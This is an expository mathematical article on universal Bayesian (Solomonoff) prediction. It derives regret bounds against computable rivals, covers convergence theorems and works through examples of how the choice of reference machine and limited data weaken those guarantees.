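# Universal Bayesian prediction when the prior may be wrong

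## Mixtures, universal priors and what it means for a prior to be wrong

Universal Bayesian prediction is a theory of how to forecast a sequence of observations without knowing what kind of process produces it. Like every Bayesian method, it starts with a prior, which is a set of weights the forecaster gives to hypotheses before seeing any data. The forecaster then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave high probability to what happened. The universal version includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, made the mathematics rigorous around 1970. The exact predictor is incomputable, so people use it as a theoretical standard or build approximations to it.

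The prior is the part of a Bayesian method that nobody can check in advance. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sketches what he calls the Bayesian establishment view, on which rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and updating by conditioning but does not constrain the prior. The prior then contains the method's assumptions, and assumptions that suit some circumstances fail in others. Solomonoff's proposal is the best-known attempt at a prior that suits all circumstances. Judging it requires some definitions, because "the prior was wrong" can mean several things, and a universal prior helps with some of them much more than with others.

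### Log loss and regret

The data are a sequence of zeros and ones that arrives one symbol at a time, such as a record of whether successive days are dry or wet. A predictor is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next symbol, given the symbols so far. A measure μ assigns a probability μ(x) to every finite sequence x, such that the empty sequence has probability 1 and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). Every measure yields a predictor by conditioning, since the probability of symbol a after x is μ(xa)/μ(x). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that classification, regression and concept learning can all be framed as sequence prediction.

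The log loss of a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. The loss is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and two bits for a probability of 1/4. A predictor that is certain has zero loss if it is right and infinite loss if it is wrong. Suppose the symbols 1, 1, 0 arrive. One predictor treats the source as a fair coin, and another treats it as a biased coin that comes up 1 three times in four. The last column of the table is for an equal mixture of the two, which the next few paragraphs explain.

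| Symbol | Fair coin: probability, loss | Biased coin: probability, loss | Equal mixture: probability, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1.000 | 3/4, 0.415 | 5/8, 0.678 |
| 1 | 1/2, 1.000 | 3/4, 0.415 | 13/20, 0.621 |
| 0 | 1/2, 1.000 | 1/4, 2.000 | 17/52, 1.613 |
| Total | 3.000 bits | 2.830 bits | 2.913 bits |

The conditional probabilities along a sequence multiply to the probability of the whole sequence, so a predictor's total log loss on x is −log μ(x). For the biased coin, 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 9/64, and −log(9/64) is 2.830 bits. Regret is the difference between two predictors' total losses on the same sequence. The fair coin's regret relative to the biased coin is 0.170 bits here. On the sequence 0, 0, 0 it would be −3 bits, because the biased coin's log loss would be two bits per symbol. The definition of regret doesn't refer to a process that generated the data, which matters when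 the existence of such a process is in doubt.

### Mixtures and the average case

A forecaster who cannot choose between the two coins can use both. Given measures μ₁, μ₂, … and positive weights w₁, w₂, … that sum to one, the mixture is the measure

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x).

Conditioning it gives

ξ(xa)/ξ(x) = Σᵢ [wᵢ μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)] × [μᵢ(xa)/μᵢ(x)].

The first bracket is the posterior weight of μᵢ by Bayes' rule and the second is the prediction of μᵢ, so the mixture's prediction is the average of its components' predictions, weighted by their posterior weights. With equal starting weights on the two coins, the first probability for a 1 is 5/8. After a 1, the weights become 2/5 for the fair coin and 3/5 for the biased one, and the next probability for a 1 is 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 3/4 = 13/20. After the second 1, the weights are 4/13 and 9/13, so the 0 that follows has probability 17/52. If a component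 gave probability zero to something that happened, its posterior weight becomes zero and stays at zero.

There is one situation in which nothing beats a mixture on average. To state it one needs the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(μ‖ρ) = Σₓ μ(x) log[μ(x)/ρ(x)],

where the sum runs over all sequences of some fixed length. It is the expected regret of ρ relative to μ when μ generates the data. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) describes it as the expected log-ratio of the likelihoods, and points out that it equals the sum, over time, of the expected divergences between the two next-symbol predictions. It is never negative: since ln t ≤ t − 1, the quantity −D(μ‖ρ) ln 2 is at most Σ(ρ(x) − μ(x)) over the sequences with μ(x) > 0, which is at most zero.

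Now suppose that nature picks a source at random with exactly the weights wᵢ and then draws the data from it. Data that arise this way have distribution ξ, so any predictor ρ has

expected log loss of ρ = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ) ≥ H(ξ),

where H(ξ) is the entropy of ξ, the expected loss of the mixture itself. That one line is the whole proof. For the two coins with equal weights and three symbols, the mixture expects to lose 2.854 bits, the fair coin 3.000 and the biased coin 3.028. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, use the same decomposition to describe the training of neural networks: a flexible enough model that minimizes average log loss over tasks drawn with weights w ends up behaving like ξ. They also quote a standard inequality that connects log loss to plain accuracy. The expected squared distance between ρ's probabilities and those of the true source μ, summed over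 all time steps, is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) times D(μ‖ρ).

The mixture's optimality depends on its weights. If the coin is fair nine times in ten, the equal mixture has an expected loss of 3.077 bits over three symbols, while a forecaster who assumed a fair coin would lose 3.000. The Bayesian mixture is optimal in a world that draws its sources from the prior, but nobody has shown that our world does so for any prior.

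### Program length and the universal prior

A universal prior puts positive weight on every computable measure, where "computable" means that a program can calculate the probabilities to any accuracy. Weighting measures by program length requires a fixed computer, usually a monotone machine, which reads its input from left to right and writes output as it goes, never erasing any. A program for a measure is a finite string. When the machine's input is that string followed by an endless stream of fair coin flips, the machine writes sequences with the measure's probabilities. For the fair coin, the program only has to copy the flips. For the biased coin, it reads two flips at a time and writes 0 if both are 0 and 1 otherwise. A coin whose bias is an arbitrary number with a hundred binary digits usually needs a program about a hundred bits longer, to specify the bias.

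The complexity K(ν) of a measure ν is the length in bits of its shortest program on the reference machine. Li and Teng then set the weights to

w(ν) = 2^−K(ν) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^−K(ν) over all the measures in the class. Z cannot exceed one, because no valid program is the beginning of another, and a theorem known as Kraft's inequality caps the sum of 2^−length over any set of strings like that. Ten extra bits of program divide the weight by 1,024.

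A prior is universal if it gives positive weight to every hypothesis in the class, which leaves the particular weights to be chosen. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives an Occam's razor argument that weights of about 2^−K(ν) are best. This still leaves open the choice of reference machine. Any universal machine can emulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching from one to another changes all complexities by at most a constant. Sterkenburg warns against relying too much on this bound, because the difference for a single sequence can be made arbitrarily large by the choice of machines.

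### Why Solomonoff and Levin needed semimeasures

There are only countably many programs, so the mixture over all computable measures can be defined mathematically, and Li and Teng use it. Levin wanted a universal object that belongs to the class it is universal for, but no computable measure is universal for the computable measures. In *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, the English translation of his 1971 dissertation, Levin (2010) gives this as one of his reasons for moving to a wider class.

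The trouble comes from programs that write a few symbols and then compute forever without writing another. No general procedure can tell which programs will do this, so a machine can list all programs but cannot list only those that keep writing. Levin included them all and accepted that some probability would be lost. For example, one program copies the first coin flip to the output, then keeps copying flips if the first was 0 and writes nothing more if it was 1. It gives probability 1/2 to sequences that begin with 1, but zero both to those that begin with 10 and to those that begin with 11, so half of the total probability is lost. A semimeasure is an assignment of probabilities that allows such losses: ν(x0) + ν(x1) may be less than ν(x), and the empty sequence may have probability below one.

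The forecaster can put the whole class in one list, and a mixture over the list, with suitable weights, is also in the class. Every member is *lower semicomputable*, meaning that a computer can approach its values from below. To estimate the probability of x, the computer runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds to the total whenever a new one produces output that begins with x. The estimate never falls, but the forecaster never learns how far it still has to rise.

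People disagree about whether the gap means anything. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* interprets it as the chance that the sequence stops, much as the universe might end at any moment. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity, and asks why, if binary sequences can encode everything, they should not encode the end of the universe too. His objection seems right for prediction, because a forecaster scored only on symbols that arrive has no use for the missing probability. Solomonoff also described a way to remove it by rescaling.

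The literature has two recipes for the prior itself. One is the mixture, now over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. The other is Solomonoff's sum over programs,

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p),

taken over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any program that merely extends another on the list. M(x) is the probability that the reference machine writes something beginning with x when its entire input consists of coin flips. The two recipes look different, and for decades the known result was only that each dominates the other, meaning that each gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that they define exactly the same class of priors, apart from a technicality about the empty sequence.

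A program for a universal machine consists of a code word that names some machine T, followed by an input for T. Grouping the programs in Solomonoff's sum by code word therefore turns the sum into a mixture with one component per machine, each with weight 2^−length(code word). Conversely, given any mixture whose weights a computer can approach from below, one can construct a universal machine whose code words for each component have a matching total weight. The result concerns the two classes as wholes, so it does not imply that, on a given machine, the program sum equals the mixture with weights 2^−K(ν). *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that the program sum counts every code word that describes a hypothesis, not only the shortest.

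Wood and colleagues also found that the universally dominant semimeasures form a strictly larger class than the universal mixtures. A semimeasure is universally dominant if, for each rival in the model class, it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives it. Their example takes a dominant semimeasure and changes its first step so that 0 and 1 each have probability exactly 1/2. The result is still dominant, but it is not a universal mixture, because a universal mixture's probabilities for the next symbol sum to less than 1 at every step. The convergence proofs use only dominance, so Wood and colleagues leave open whether the extra structure of Solomonoff's priors has any benefit.

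### Three ways for a prior to be wrong

Statisticians classify problems by whether the true process is on the list of candidate models. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes Bernardo and Smith's 1994 scheme, which calls a problem M-closed if one of the listed models is the true process, M-complete if a true model exists but is not on the list, and M-open if, in addition, nobody can write the true process down, for want of concepts, computing power, time or expertise. (M here is the list of models, not Solomonoff's M.) *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) says that the definitions of the complete and open cases "are not entirely agreed upon", and *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) takes M-open problems to be ones where no true model exists. In information theory, *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) similarly distinguishes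 between data from a source inside the hypothesis class, data from a source in some larger class, and an arbitrary individual sequence about which one assumes nothing.

All of these schemes concern the list and not the weights, so they miss a common way for a prior to fail, in which the truth is on the list but has hardly any weight. A more useful division here separates a true source with too little weight, a true source with no weight, and data with no true source in any useful sense.

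Giving the truth too little weight is the mildest way for a prior to be wrong, because data can correct it. Suppose the biased coin is the true source and the forecaster gave it a weight of 1/1,024, with the rest on the fair coin. Each symbol shifts the log odds towards the biased coin by 0.189 bits on average, so the two coins reach equal weight after around 53 symbols. The harm is this delay and the forecaster's losses during it.

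If a hypothesis has zero prior weight, no amount of data can raise it. Suppose the two coins hold all the weight, but the source alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The posterior settles on the fair coin, the better of two bad hypotheses, and the mixture loses 1,001 bits over the first thousand symbols. If the forecaster had moved one millionth of the weight to the rule "alternate, starting with 1", the total loss would have been at most 20 bits. How much a tiny weight helps depends on how much data there will be. Giving the truth a weight of 2^−1,000,000 instead of zero makes practically no difference to a forecaster who will only ever see a thousand symbols.

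It is harder to say what it means for there to be no true source. An author produced the letters of a novel, coded here in binary, but it is far from clear that the next letter has a true probability. We could call the program that prints this exact text the source, since such a program exists for any finite record. But a program that lists n symbols verbatim is about n bits long and has a weight of about 2^−n, so the data make it credible only once the record is over. Such a source gives a forecaster nothing to learn. Expected losses also have no clear meaning here, since there is no source over which to take the expectation.

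A universal prior is meant first of all to avoid giving the truth zero weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the aim as choosing the class of hypotheses so that the assumption "the truth is in the class" restricts as little as possible. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, makes the stronger claim that Solomonoff completed the Bayesian framework with a unique and universal choice of both model class and prior. It is hard to call the choice unique when each reference machine gives a different prior. The choice is also universal only within limits, because sources that no program can simulate still get no weight. An example is a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, though computable coins can approximate it as closely as one likes. Sterkenburg says it is hard to evaluate whether all processes in nature are computable, and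 he recalls the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, nature is not under the computability restrictions that bind statisticians.

A universal prior limits the harm from giving the true source too little weight, but does not remove it. If the true source is ν, the extra loss is roughly K(ν) bits. This is trivial if ν has a short program, but severe if ν is a detailed model that takes a million bits to write down and there is little data. To someone who knows that such a complicated ν is likely, the universal prior is itself a bad prior, because it gives ν far too little weight.

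If there is no true source, the prior cannot be right, and its posterior weights no longer measure how likely a hypothesis is to be true. Regret still makes sense because it only compares two predictors' total losses on the sequence that occurred. On any sequence, the regret of M relative to a given computable predictor stays below a constant that does not depend on the length of the data. This bound allows M to do badly if every computable predictor does badly on the sequence.

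## Deriving the guarantee against any computable rival

The bound on M's regret is a special case of a bound that holds for every mixture, and the general proof is very short. Take the mixture ξ(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ μⱼ(x) and single out one component, μᵢ. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x) for every finite sequence x.

Hutter calls this property dominance. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into total log losses and reverses the inequality:

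−log ξ(x) ≤ −log μᵢ(x) − log wᵢ.

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of component μᵢ. The mixture's regret relative to μᵢ is therefore at most −log wᵢ. For the equal mixture of a fair and a biased coin, this bound is one bit, regardless of the sequence's length.

Bayes' rule also gives the exact regret. The ratio μᵢ(x)/ξ(x) equals the posterior weight of μᵢ divided by its prior weight, and the regret is the logarithm of that ratio. After the symbols 1, 1, 0, the biased coin's weight has risen from 1/2 to 9/17, so the regret is log(18/17), or about 0.08 bits. This matches the gap between the mixture's 2.913 bits and the biased coin's 2.830. Since a posterior weight cannot exceed one, the regret cannot exceed −log wᵢ. It approaches that limit only when μᵢ holds nearly all the weight, and by then the mixture's predictions nearly match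 those of μᵢ.

The proof treats the sequence x only as a fixed string. It takes no expectation, assumes no source, and doesn't require the symbols to be independent or the future to resemble the past. Even an opponent who knew every weight in the mixture and chose each symbol to do the most damage could not raise the regret above −log wᵢ. For this reason Sterkenburg also describes a mixture as an aggregator that pools the forecasts of many predictors, an approach known as prediction with expert advice. A component can then be any forecasting method, even one that is not a candidate for the truth, and −log wᵢ is the most that the mixture can lose by not having used that method from the start.

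### From one component to every computable measure

M's probabilities come from feeding coin flips to the reference machine. Let p be the shortest program for a computable measure ν, so that p is K(ν) bits long. The first flips spell out p with probability 2^−K(ν). When they do, the remaining flips serve as the random input of p, and the output begins with x with probability ν(x). Other inputs may lead to x as well, so

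M(x) ≥ 2^−K(ν) ν(x),

and the regret of M relative to ν is at most K(ν) bits on every finite sequence. Hutter has an additional constant in his version, because he measures K on a different type of machine and because M matches the mixture with weights 2^−K(ν) only up to a constant factor.

For the biased coin, 9/64 of the program's possible random inputs produce an output beginning with 110. If the program is k bits long, it contributes 2^−k × 9/64 to M(110).

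M is a semimeasure, so its next-symbol probabilities can sum to less than one, but this doesn't weaken the bound. Solomonoff's rescaling divides both probabilities by their sum, which never lowers the probability of the symbol that arrives and so never increases the loss. If a source of complexity k generates the data, the expected total of the missing probability over all steps is at most k ln 2, according to Solomonoff's 2008 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*.

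Because the inequality holds for all computable measures at once, one can write it as a bound on M's own loss:

−log M(x) ≤ min over ν of [K(ν) − log ν(x)].

The bound holds even if a critic picks the rival after seeing the data. A rival tailored to the data will have a small loss, but its program will usually be long, and the bound adds the program's length to the loss.

### A rival with its own prior

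The derivation works for any rule ν whose probabilities a program can calculate, whether or not ν is a theory of how the data arise. The rule can even be a Bayesian forecaster with a prior and a model class of her own. Suppose she uses the mixture P(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ νⱼ(x), or an integral over a continuous family of models. If a program can calculate P(x), then P is a computable measure, so M(x) ≥ 2^−K(P) P(x), and M loses at most K(P) bits more than she does. K(P) is the length of a complete description of her method, including her list of models, her weights on them, and any constants or past data she built in.

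The source of the data does not appear in this argument, so it may be incomputable. The models that P averages over may also be incomputable, as long as P itself is computable. In Hutter's example, the forecaster has a uniform prior over all coin biases between 0 and 1. Only countably many of these biases are computable, but the average over all of them has a simple formula. A sequence with n₁ ones and n₀ zeros has probability n₁! n₀!/(n₁ + n₀ + 1)!, and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₀ + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. A short program can calculate this rule, so M never falls behind it by more than the length of that program.

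The result carries over to averages. Let μ be any source at all, computable or not. Since log(μ/M) = log(μ/P) + log(P/M), and the last term is at most K(P) on every sequence, taking expectations under μ gives

D(μ‖M) ≤ D(μ‖P) + K(P).

If P forecasts an incomputable source well (for instance, a coin with an incomputable bias), then so does M, with at most K(P) bits of extra expected loss. Hutter concludes that M is superior or equal to every computable mixture, whatever its model class and weights. Calling M superior is fair in the long run, when a fixed number of bits no longer matters, but too generous for short records.

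A computable rival doesn't always dominate M in return. On a sequence of n ones, Laplace's rule has a total loss of log(n + 1) bits, which grows without limit, while M's total loss stays below the complexity of the rule "always 1". Laplace took the sun to have risen on 1,826,213 days. His rule's total loss over that record is 20.8 bits, and it grows by about one bit each time the record doubles. The loss keeps growing because his uniform prior gives no weight to a bias of exactly 1, whereas a universal prior gives it some. After n sunrises, Laplace's rule gives the next k sunrises a joint probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which falls to zero as k grows, however large n is.

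One can also compare the priors themselves. Suppose P's weights vⱼ are computable and its models are computable too. There is a code in which the name of model νⱼ takes about −log vⱼ bits, because the weights sum to at most one. A program that contains P's list and weights, followed by that code word, is a program for νⱼ. So, up to a constant,

K(νⱼ) ≤ K(v) − log vⱼ,

where K(v) is the length of the program for the list and weights. The universal weight 2^−K(νⱼ) is therefore never smaller than P's weight by more than a factor of about 2^K(v). Hutter uses this to argue that no reasonable prior can lead to substantially better bounds, where "reasonable" means that a short program can calculate it. The argument doesn't cover a prior that takes a million bits to describe, since K(v) is then a million bits too.

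### When a computable source generates the data

Solomonoff's own theorem, which he published in 1978, assumes more and concludes something different. It assumes that a computable measure μ generates the data. The regret of M relative to μ is at most K(μ) on every sequence, so its average under μ, the divergence D(μ‖M), is at most K(μ) as well. Let pₜ be the probability that μ gives to a 1 at step t, given the symbols so far, and let qₜ be the probability that M gives to it after rescaling. Counting both symbols, the squared distance between the two predictions at that step is 2(qₜ − pₜ)². The inequality that Li and Teng quote caps the expected sum of these distances at ln 2 times D(μ‖M), so

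Σₜ E[(qₜ − pₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2/2) K(μ) ≈ 0.35 K(μ).

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total, so the difference between M's probability and the true one tends to zero with μ-probability 1. If K(μ) is 100, the total expected squared error is at most 34.7. Each step where M's probability is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total squared error, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,470.

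The total error is unlikely to exceed the bound on its expected value by much. Hutter gives a version of the theorem that measures error by the Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the two predictors' probabilities. The expected total is at most K(μ) ln 2, and the chance that the actual total exceeds this figure by more than c is at most e^(−c/2), or about 0.7% for c = 10. Convergence with probability 1 still allows exceptional sequences on which the predictions don't converge. *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* constructs a predictor that converges on every sequence passing all effective tests of randomness for μ, but this predictor is not universal.

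The regret bound holds without assuming that any source generated the symbols, and it doesn't imply that the predicted probabilities converge. Suppose one predictor always gives probability 1/2, and another happens to give the arriving symbol probability 3/4 at odd steps and 1/3 at even steps. Since 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, their total losses are equal after every second symbol and never differ by more than 0.585 bits, yet their predictions never agree. If a fair coin generated the symbols, the second predictor could not keep matching the first one's total loss. Deviating from 1/2 would raise its expected loss to 1.21 bits at odd steps and 1.08 bits at even steps, compared with 1 bit per step for the first predictor.

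Similarly, any two universal predictors have bounded regret relative to each other, but Sterkenburg reports that for every pair there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge. He uses "reliability" for convergence to the true probabilities when the source is computable, and "optimality" for low loss whenever some computable predictor has low loss. He compares optimality to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach argued that induction cannot be guaranteed to succeed, but that it does succeed wherever any method would. Optimality is more useful to someone who doubts that the data have a computable source, though it only concerns relative performance.

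### A sequence of complexity 100

The guarantee is easiest to picture for a sequence with no randomness. Suppose a 100-bit program prints an infinite sequence. The measure that gives this sequence probability 1 then has complexity 100, and its predictor has no loss on the sequence. M's regret relative to that predictor is therefore M's total loss, which can never exceed 100 bits.

Let mₜ be the probability that M gives to the bit that arrives at step t. Since 1 − m is at most −ln m,

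Σₜ (1 − mₜ) ≤ Σₜ −ln mₜ ≤ 100 ln 2 ≈ 69.3.

The summed error is the total amount by which M's probabilities for the right bits fall short of 1, and it is at most 69.3 over the entire infinite sequence. M can give the right bit a probability under 0.5 at most about 100 times, because each such prediction adds at least one bit to the loss. A probability under 0.9 adds at least 0.152 bits, so it can occur at most 657 times. A probability under 0.99 can occur at most about 6,900 times, and at every other step M gives the right bit a probability of at least 0.99.

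The bound limits the total error but not when errors happen. Hutter stresses that, after a given number of observations, it gives no guarantee about the next prediction. His example is a sequence of ones. After n ones, M gives the next symbol a probability of about 2^−K(n) of being 0, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. This probability is below 1/n for most n, but it jumps at numbers with short descriptions, such as 2^20. The jumps cannot be too large too often, because their total must stay within the bound.

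### Can a computable reasoner beat M?

The regret bound has figured in a long argument about whether Solomonoff's prior makes sense in a universe that might not be computable. Dai (2009), in the mailing-list thread *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, saw no reason to assume that the universe must be computable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the online forum LessWrong, replied that Solomonoff's prior is an attempt to beat any computable distribution that someone could put over the universe, not to assume that the universe is computable. He added that the mixture already includes a person's reasoning about incomputable things if that reasoning is itself computable.

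The LessWrong post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* gives the argument a precise form, in which a computable human cannot beat Solomonoff's predictor in accumulated log score by more than a constant, even if the universe is uncomputable "and loves the human". Another post, *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is*, proves the result through data compression. Any computable forecaster's probabilities yield a code that describes x in about −log P(x) bits, and the decoder followed by the code word is a program that prints x. The post recommends thinking of Solomonoff's hypotheses as ways of reasoning rather than possible worlds. In betting terms, a gambler who bets at even odds and splits his capital in proportion to M's probabilities always has at least 2^−K(P) times the capital of one who starts with the same sum and bets by P.

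This claim is correct for log loss, since it is the bound against P with the human's forecasts in place of P. It holds even for a sequence designed to defeat M, in which each bit is the one to which M assigns the lower probability. M's loss is then at least one bit per symbol, while a fair-coin predictor's is exactly one. But M's total excess loss over the fair coin can't exceed the complexity of the fair coin, so M's probabilities must approach one half quickly enough for the excess losses to have a finite sum.

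The same trick does defeat any computable predictor. A program can compute the probabilities that such a predictor p assigns and always write a bit to which p gives at most one half. After n symbols, p has lost at least n bits. The sequence is computable, so some computable rival predicts it without loss, and p's regret relative to that rival grows without bound. Sterkenburg gives this proof as a simple form of Hilary Putnam's argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. M avoids the problem only because it is incomputable. The sequence that defeats M is therefore incomputable too, and no computable rival can predict it. The LessWrong argument thus shows that no computable method can beat M by much, but someone limited to computable methods could not adopt M.

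The argument also requires the rival to work from the same data as M. Suppose a forecaster has a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. If the oracle's answers are part of the observed sequence and she uses them to predict other things, she still follows a computable rule for turning past symbols into probabilities, so M's total loss exceeds hers by at most a constant. If she consults the oracle in private, the theorem no longer applies. A comment under *Does Solomonoff always win*, a LessWrong post from 2011, gives an example using Chaitin's constant, a number whose binary digits no program can predict better than chance in the long run. With private access to the oracle, she can calculate every digit, while M's probabilities settle near one half, so her lead grows by about one bit per digit.

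Dai raised a subtler objection, that people can state beliefs using numbers they cannot calculate. Someone might give an event the probability 1/BB(100), where BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine that eventually stops can take. No program can calculate BB(n) for every n. Some program does output BB(100), though perhaps nobody could identify it, so using this one value only adds to the constant. The objection does hold for a rule that needs infinitely many of these values, because such a rule is not a computable predictor and the guarantee does not cover it.

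A person may disagree with the prior about whether the oracle exists. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argues that even a generalised Solomonoff prior could give zero probability to an alien's claim to own a device outside the prior's range, where a person would give it a small positive probability. This difference cannot give the person an unlimited lead in log score if their forecasts of the observations are computable. However, a commenter on *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is* points out that nobody has proved that human reasoning would remain computable in a universe where other things are not.

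The bound also applies only to passive prediction under log loss. *Does Solomonoff always win* describes a game of forced guesses in which M loses without limit while a simple fixed rule does not, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that a badly chosen prior can make a Bayesian agent act disastrously. Even for passive prediction under log loss, the bound is weak when its constant is large. For a human rival, the constant is the length of a program that reproduces that person's forecasts, and this length could exceed the number of symbols anyone will ever observe.

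## Checking what the guarantee says about limited data

M's regret relative to a computable predictor P is at most K(P) bits, however long the record is. If K(P) is 1,000, the bound allows M to lose up to 1,000 bits more than P on a record of 100 symbols. A fair-coin predictor loses one bit per symbol, or only 100 bits on that record, so the bound is too loose to be useful there. On a million symbols, the same bound limits M's average regret to 0.001 bits per symbol.

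M cannot really do ten times worse than guessing on an ordinary reference machine, because the fair coin is itself a computable measure with a small complexity c, so M's total loss is at most n + c bits on n symbols. M satisfies both bounds at once:

−log M(x) ≤ min[−log P(x) + K(P), n + c].

The bound through P is better only once P has saved about K(P) bits compared with guessing. The table, which ignores c, shows this for a predictor with complexity 1,000 that loses 0.8 bits per symbol.

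| Symbols | P's loss | Bound on M's loss through P | Bound through the fair coin | Largest excess over P, per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 1,080 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 801,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

This P saves 0.2 bits per symbol, so the two bounds cross at 5,000 symbols. If a P of the same complexity saved only 0.01 bits per symbol, they would cross at 100,000. The length of the record therefore matters less than how much P improves on guessing.

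When data is limited, a rough version of P can give a better bound than P itself. Suppose most of P's 1,000 bits specify constants to many decimal places, and a version with rounded constants takes only 200 bits but loses 0.82 bits per symbol instead of 0.8. After 10,000 symbols, the rounded version gives a bound of 8,400 bits, compared with 9,000 for P. The exact P gives the better bound only after 40,000 symbols.

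All of these figures treat K(P) and c as given, but both depend on the reference machine.

### The invariance theorem

Solomonoff hinted in 1964 at a theorem that limits this dependence, and Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each stated it independently later in the decade. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, gives it in the following form. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a finite string z such that U, when its input is z followed by anything at all, does exactly what V does with the rest of the input. The string z is a compiler from V to U. If z is c bits long, then putting z in front of a program for V gives a program for U, so

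K_U(ν) ≤ K_V(ν) + c for every measure ν, and M_U(x) ≥ 2^−c M_V(x) for every sequence x.

A second compiler gives the same inequalities in the other direction, possibly with a different constant. So on any sequence, the total losses of the two universal predictors differ by at most the length of the longer compiler.

The theorem puts no limit on that length, so anyone free to choose the second machine can make it as large as they like.

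### A machine that makes M predict badly

Take an ordinary machine U and any computable measure κ. A new machine V reads its first input bit. If the bit is 0, V runs a program for κ on the rest of the input. If the input begins with 1,000 ones, V runs U on whatever follows them. On all other inputs V writes nothing. V is universal, because it can do anything that U can do, and its prior is

M_V(x) = ½ κ(x) + 2^−1000 M_U(x).

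The measure κ now has a one-bit code, and every program for U is 1,000 bits longer. For a rival with complexity 100 on U, the regret bound rises from 100 bits to 1,100. The largest average excess rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011 bits per symbol over a million symbols, which hardly matters, but from 0.1 to 1.1 over 1,000 symbols, which is more than the loss from guessing. The fair coin no longer offers much protection either, because its program is also 1,000 bits longer. Over 100 symbols, M_V's loss can reach about 1,100 bits, compared with little more than 100 for M_U.

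The timing of the extra loss depends on κ. If κ predicts ones forever with certainty, M_V predicts ones with near-certainty until the first 0, where it loses roughly 1,000 bits. After that, κ has no weight left, and M_V makes exactly the same predictions as M_U. If κ is instead the fair coin and the source is a biased coin that comes up 1 three times in four, no single symbol rules out κ. Each symbol adds an average of 0.189 bits of evidence for the biased coin, so M_V keeps predicting close to one half for at least about 5,300 symbols. In both cases, M_V's total loss exceeds that of M_U by at most 1,000 bits.

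Leike concludes from the limit on M's wrong predictions of a computable sequence that, in this sense, prediction works for any choice of machine. But the limit is the sequence's complexity on the chosen machine. For a sequence of complexity 100 on U, changing to V raises it from 100 wrong predictions to as many as 1,100, and someone who will only ever make 500 predictions then has no guarantee at all. (For agents that act on their predictions, Leike shows that there can be no invariance theorem even of this kind.)

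### Why two universal priors can disagree

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much two priors can differ on one string. Suppose a coin is tossed a million times and the result is called s. An ordinary machine, U_nice, almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. Another machine, U_bad, prints s if its input is 0, and runs U_nice on the rest of the input if the first bit is 1. U_bad is also universal, and it gives s a probability above one half. Müller thinks the smaller probability is clearly the better answer, but algorithmic information theory treats all universal machines equally.

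The regret bound gives no reason to prefer U_nice either. U_bad lengthens every other program by only one bit, so a predictor based on it never loses more than one bit more than a predictor based on U_nice. If s occurs, the predictor based on U_nice loses about a million bits more than the one based on U_bad. U_bad seems wrong because it treats s as likely in advance, but a regret bound cannot measure whether that is reasonable.

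If two machines are fixed first, the ratio between their priors stays within fixed limits on every sequence. But if the sequence x is fixed first, someone can choose a second machine that gives the one-bit code to a measure that rules out x and lengthens all other programs by c bits. This divides the prior probability of x by 2^c, and c can be any number. Sterkenburg thinks that the complexity of a single finite sequence looks arbitrary when the sequence is fixed first. The growth of complexity along an infinite sequence is more robust, because the choice of universal machine doesn't affect whether the complexity stays bounded, grows with the logarithm of the length, or grows in proportion to the length.

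Theorists usually deal with the problem by keeping only the results that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this practice and adopts it for its own theory. One such result is that, after a run of n ones, the probability of another 1 tends to 1 as n grows. But how long the run must be before the probability reaches 0.9 depends on the machine. On the machine V with the fair coin as κ, the probability of another 1 is still almost exactly one half after a run of 900 ones.

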